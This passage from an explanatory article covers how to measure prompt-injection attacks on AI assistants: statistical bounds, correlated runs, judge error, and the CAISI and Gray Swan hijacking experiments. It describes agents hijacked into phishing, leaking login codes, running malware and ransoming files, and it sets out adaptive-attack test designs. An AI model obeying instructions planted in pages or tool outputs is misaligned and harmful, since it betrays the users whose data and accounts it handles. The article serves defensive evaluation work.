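Now suppose the summary comes back without "marigold". This disproves the claim that the assistant always obeys, but little else. After n independent failures and no successes, the highest rate that remains plausible is the one at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

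upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all of them failures | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

After a single failure, the attack might still work 19 times out of 20.

Even 299 failures only limit the success rate of attempts like those 299, and a stronger attacker can change the result. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had groups of AI agents work together on injections for 100 simulated scenarios, in which the planted text arrived in a tool's output. Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks from three weaker Gemini models in all 100 scenarios, with up to 150 tries in each. By the formula above, that result would put the share of breakable scenarios below about 3%. When Argon itself was the attacker, it broke 13 scenarios within 150 tries and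 34 within the full 320.

The same model therefore resisted attack in 100%, 87% or 66% of scenarios, depending on who attacked it and for how long. The 3% bound accounts for chance in the choice of scenarios but not for a better attacker. The team tested the models without Google's outer defences, so these rates don't describe Google's products.

*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) points out that an attacker needs only one successful attack, so testers have to try many kinds, including adaptive attacks like those Nasr and colleagues used.

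A failed attack can also mislead if its goal was obviously harmful. A model may refuse to send a password to a stranger because doing so is dangerous, without detecting that the request came from a web page. Kurakin and colleagues therefore gave their attackers goals that were mostly harmless but unrelated to the user's task, such as logging someone's vital signs while the model was booking a tutoring session. A model that does this has followed an instruction from the wrong source, even if the action does little damage.

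### What counts as a try

Testers who run an attack many times still have to decide which attempts to count. Participants in Gray Swan's competition could try an attack and see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. The 8,648 successes that Dziemian and colleagues report are 3.2% of the 271,588 attempts, but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. The 3.2% rate is the better guide to how often a participant's draft worked, because the 12.8% rate mostly reflects how well participants could recognise a success.

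Chouldechova and colleagues give a more extreme example from research on jailbreaks. One study reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for an established one. For their own method, the researchers sampled 392 responses to each harmful request and counted a success if the most promising response worked. For the established method, they sampled one response per request. If each response had a 1% chance of succeeding, at least one of 392 independent responses would succeed 98% of the time, so the figures don't show which method is better.

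Repeated sampling can produce a high success rate even without an attack. Chouldechova's team took the unaltered requests from another study and sampled 50 responses to each from Llama 2, an old model, at a setting that makes its answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The original study had reported 31%, using one response per request and its own judge.

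### Why 200 runs can carry the information of 36

The formulas above assume that attempts are independent, but repeated runs on the same page usually aren't. Suppose a tester writes 20 pages and tests the assistant on each one ten times. The assistant might obey one page's instruction in nearly every run and ignore another's every time. After a few runs the tester knows roughly how the assistant treats each page, and more runs on the same pages add little information about how it would treat others.

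Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they survey several patients from each clinic, because patients at one clinic tend to resemble each other. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives the usual correction, called the design effect. For web pages, it becomes

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of runs per page, and ρ measures how alike the runs on one page are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always agree. With ten runs per page and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so 200 runs carry about as much information as 200 / 5.5, or about 36, runs on different pages.

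Repeating the test more times on each page hardly helps. With 100 runs per page, the tester would have 2,000 runs but only as much information as about 40 independent runs would give, which is the most that 20 pages can provide at this correlation. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the extreme case for patients, in which everyone in a group is identical and there is no advantage in measuring more than one.

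If all 200 runs of an injection attack failed, the formula for independent attempts would give an upper bound of 1.5% on the attack's success rate. If the runs were correlated and equivalent to only 36 independent ones, the bound would be roughly 8%. The tester would have to take the correlation from another experiment, because 200 identical results contain no information about it.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions. Repeating each question reduces the noise from the model's randomness but not from the choice of questions. In his example, the questions range evenly from ones the model always gets wrong to ones it always gets right. Asking each question twice then reduces the variance of the result by a third, asking four times reduces it by half, and no number of repeats can reduce it by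 more than two thirds. A tester who can do more runs should therefore usually use them to test new pages.

Ignoring such groups can make a result look far more precise than it is. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors from typical evaluations of language models are 40–60% too small. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing evaluations, warns that one model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

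Different pages can also be too similar. If the planted instructions come from the same few templates, 200 pages might contain only a few dozen distinct attacks.

### The hijacking experiments of January 2025

In January 2025 the body now called the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published experiments that measured the effects of a better attack and of more tries. The agents ran on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in October 2024. The attacks' success rates are now only of historical interest, but they show how much a result depends on the test.

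CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how the team started with AgentDojo, which simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. Each scenario pairs an ordinary task from the user with a malicious one planted in data the agent reads. The team first had to fix various bugs in the standard scenarios. Faults in a test can make an attack fail or seem to succeed.

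The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The team and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this particular model, using a random selection of the workspace tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time on workspace tasks they hadn't used during development, so that rate wasn't just the result of fitting the text to a few familiar cases. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments.

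CAISI also looked at five malicious tasks separately: sending a harmless email to a stranger; running a malicious program; passing on a login code; sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was meeting that day; and stealing the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate in a single attempt was 57%, but rates varied widely by task, with a high rate for the malicious program and a low one for the file theft.

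The team then tried each attack 25 times and counted it as successful if it worked at least once. The average rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had had the same independent 57% chance, the probability of at least one success would have been

1 − 0.43^25 > 99.9999%

The average stopped at 80% because the cases were so different. An attack with a 10% chance of working on each try would work at least once in 25 tries 93% of the time, so some cases must have had a much lower chance than 10%. For example, if four tasks each succeeded on 71% of tries and a fifth never did, the average would be 57% for one try and 80% for 25. CAISI's real results were less tidy, and the differences may have come partly from the user's task as well as the attacker's. But the 57% average clearly didn't mean that each attack had about an even chance of working.

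For the same reason, an average can hide the cases that matter most. A success rate of 57% would be far more serious if the successes came mainly from the malicious program than if they came mainly from harmless emails.

### Other explanations for the result

The woman with the bicycle page also has to rule out other reasons why "marigold" did or didn't appear.

The assistant may never have fetched the page. Some assistants write a plausible summary from search results or the page's address, and a missing "marigold" then looks like resistance to the injection. She can check her server's log for the visit, although an assistant that reads a stored copy may leave no entry. A better check is to put an invented fact, such as a made-up serial number, next to the planted line and ask the assistant about it afterwards. If the line is in an HTML comment, the fact has to go there too, because a tool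 may pass on only the visible text.

An attack that works in a test means little if the user's request already covered the action. If the request was "do what this page says", the assistant did what its user asked, so by OpenAI's definition there was no injection. Less obvious wording can have a similar effect. The email attack that OpenAI said worked 50% of the time was tested with a request to "read and check every source" that might have information about a new employee process, which gave the assistant a reason to look up employee records. A tester can guard against this by asking only for a summary and having someone who hasn't seen the page decide whether the assistant's action falls within that request.

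Memory and settings can skew the result in either direction. For example, she may have spent the previous week discussing prompt injection with the same assistant, or once have told it to follow any formatting instructions it finds. She should use a new account with memory off, start a new conversation for each run, and record which tools and reasoning settings are on. Miller advises against reducing the model's randomness to get steadier results, unless the tester wants to study the model at that setting, because doing so can change the model's behaviour and bias the score.

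Another possibility is that the model changed between tests. Anthropic gave two models the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent in CAISI's experiments ran on the second, which was much more resistant to known attacks than the first. Someone who tried an old attack on both might have thought the attack was unreliable when the model had changed. Testers can record the exact version if the product shows it, mix pages with and without planted instructions in random order over a short period, and repeat the earliest runs at the end.

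Finally, people may have published only the successes. Testers can prevent this by announcing the number of attempts beforehand and publishing all of them. They can also rerun a successful page in new sessions and calculate its success rate from those later runs alone, because including the run that got the page chosen would, on average, overstate the rate. In Gray Swan's transfer test, many attacks that had worked once failed on a second run.

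### A test of the general claim

A test of the general claim has to cover different assistants, pages, tasks and attacks. It also has to combine them, because an attack may work only when a particular assistant is doing a particular task. One possible design for attacks with fixed wording is:

| What varies | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 6 | Products from different developers, with their usual tools and filters |
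| Page | 60 | One page from each of 60 sites, including shops, forums and news |
| User's task | 3 | Summarise the page, answer a question, fill in a form |
| Text on the page | 3 | Nothing added, an instruction found on a real site, an instruction written to suit the page |
| Repeats | 3 | Separate new conversations |

Testing every combination takes 6 × 60 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 9,720 runs. The design uses 60 sites because 59 independent failed attacks bring the upper bound on the attack's success rate down to 5%. If one assistant resisted one kind of attack on all 60 pages, the tester could draw a useful conclusion about that assistant and that attack. The validated collection in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* could supply real instructions, if the tester didn't take them all from the same few templates. The tester could plant them in private copies of the pages so that other people's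 assistants wouldn't find them.

The pages with nothing added are controls. No assistant says "marigold" by chance, but one might recommend a certain hotel without a planted instruction. If it recommends the hotel in 60% of runs with the instruction and 55% without, the instruction probably accounts for only about five percentage points. Miller recommends comparing results question by question, which here means comparing each page with its own clean version. This removes much of the noise from differences between pages.

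Two more controls follow the approach of *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which tests its method on cases with a known answer. The tester can compare two batches of clean runs, where any difference must be noise. The tester can also have the user give the planted instruction directly. If the assistant can't or won't carry it out then, ignoring it on the page isn't evidence that the assistant resists injection.

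The tester should decide what counts as success before the first run. A program that simply searched for "marigold" would also count an assistant that warned its user about a strange line asking for the word. Small errors like this matter most when successes are rare. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relationship for a judge that makes mistakes:

measured rate = (share of real successes it catches) × p + (share of failures it wrongly counts) × (1 − p)

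If the true rate p is 0.5% and the judge catches every success but also counts 1% of failures as successes, the measured rate is about 1.5%, three times the true rate. A judge can also distort comparisons between assistants. In an example from the same paper, two systems both fail half the time, and a judge is right about 80% of each system's responses. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so the measured rates average 60% for one and 46% for the other. Testers should therefore check a sample of the judge's decisions separately for each assistant.

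The fixed instructions show what an ordinary page might do, but the claim also covers determined attackers. The test needs a second part, in which skilled people and automated attackers revise their text against each assistant. Each should get the same number of tries, say 300 per scenario. As in CAISI's experiments, they should develop attacks on one set of tasks, then freeze the wording and test it on another. The report should give the success rate after one, ten, 100 and 300 tries, since a single figure would hide the effect that Kurakin's team found. It should also state what the attackers could see. In that team's tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 73% of the time when its reasoning was hidden from the attacker and 61% when it was visible.

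The tester should keep a record of every run. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated some earlier experiments because the published records weren't detailed enough to reanalyse.

### What would confirm or refute each reading

If the claim means that any page could carry planted instructions, it can be true even if the model doesn't obey them. The invented fact is enough to test whether text that someone else can put on the page reaches the assistant's context. No sample can prove that such text would get through on every page on the web. But if it got through on all of 299 randomly chosen pages, exceptions would probably make up less than about 1% of the pages the sample was drawn from. A page from which the assistant's tools removed every possible planted instruction would refute the literal claim for that assistant, though another assistant might still receive the text.

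To show that any assistant is affected, a test must find at least one attack for each assistant tested that works repeatedly and produces the behavior more often than the clean page does. The attack can differ between assistants. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports this kind of result for Gray Swan's 13 models, which all failed at least once but at sharply different rates. Even if those had been a random sample of all models, up to about 21% of models could still be immune, according to the formula for failures.

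An assistant that never obeyed planted instructions would refute this reading, but no test can show that an assistant never will. If an assistant was shown to have read the planted text and still resisted strong adaptive attackers in every scenario, that would be good evidence that it can resist attackers with similar skill and a similar number of tries. An assistant that resisted only because it couldn't open the pages wouldn't count.

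To test the claim that attacks work dependably, the tester has to choose a threshold in advance. Suppose "dependably" means that at least half of first attempts succeed on most assistants. The results would support the claim if, for most assistants, the whole confidence interval for the success rate lay above 50%, and refute it if the whole interval lay below 50%. The intervals would have to allow for repeated runs on the same page. If too many of them included 50%, the tester would need more pages.

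The threshold also has to specify how many tries the attacker gets. An attack that works 2% of the time isn't dependable for someone who gets one try, but it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries.
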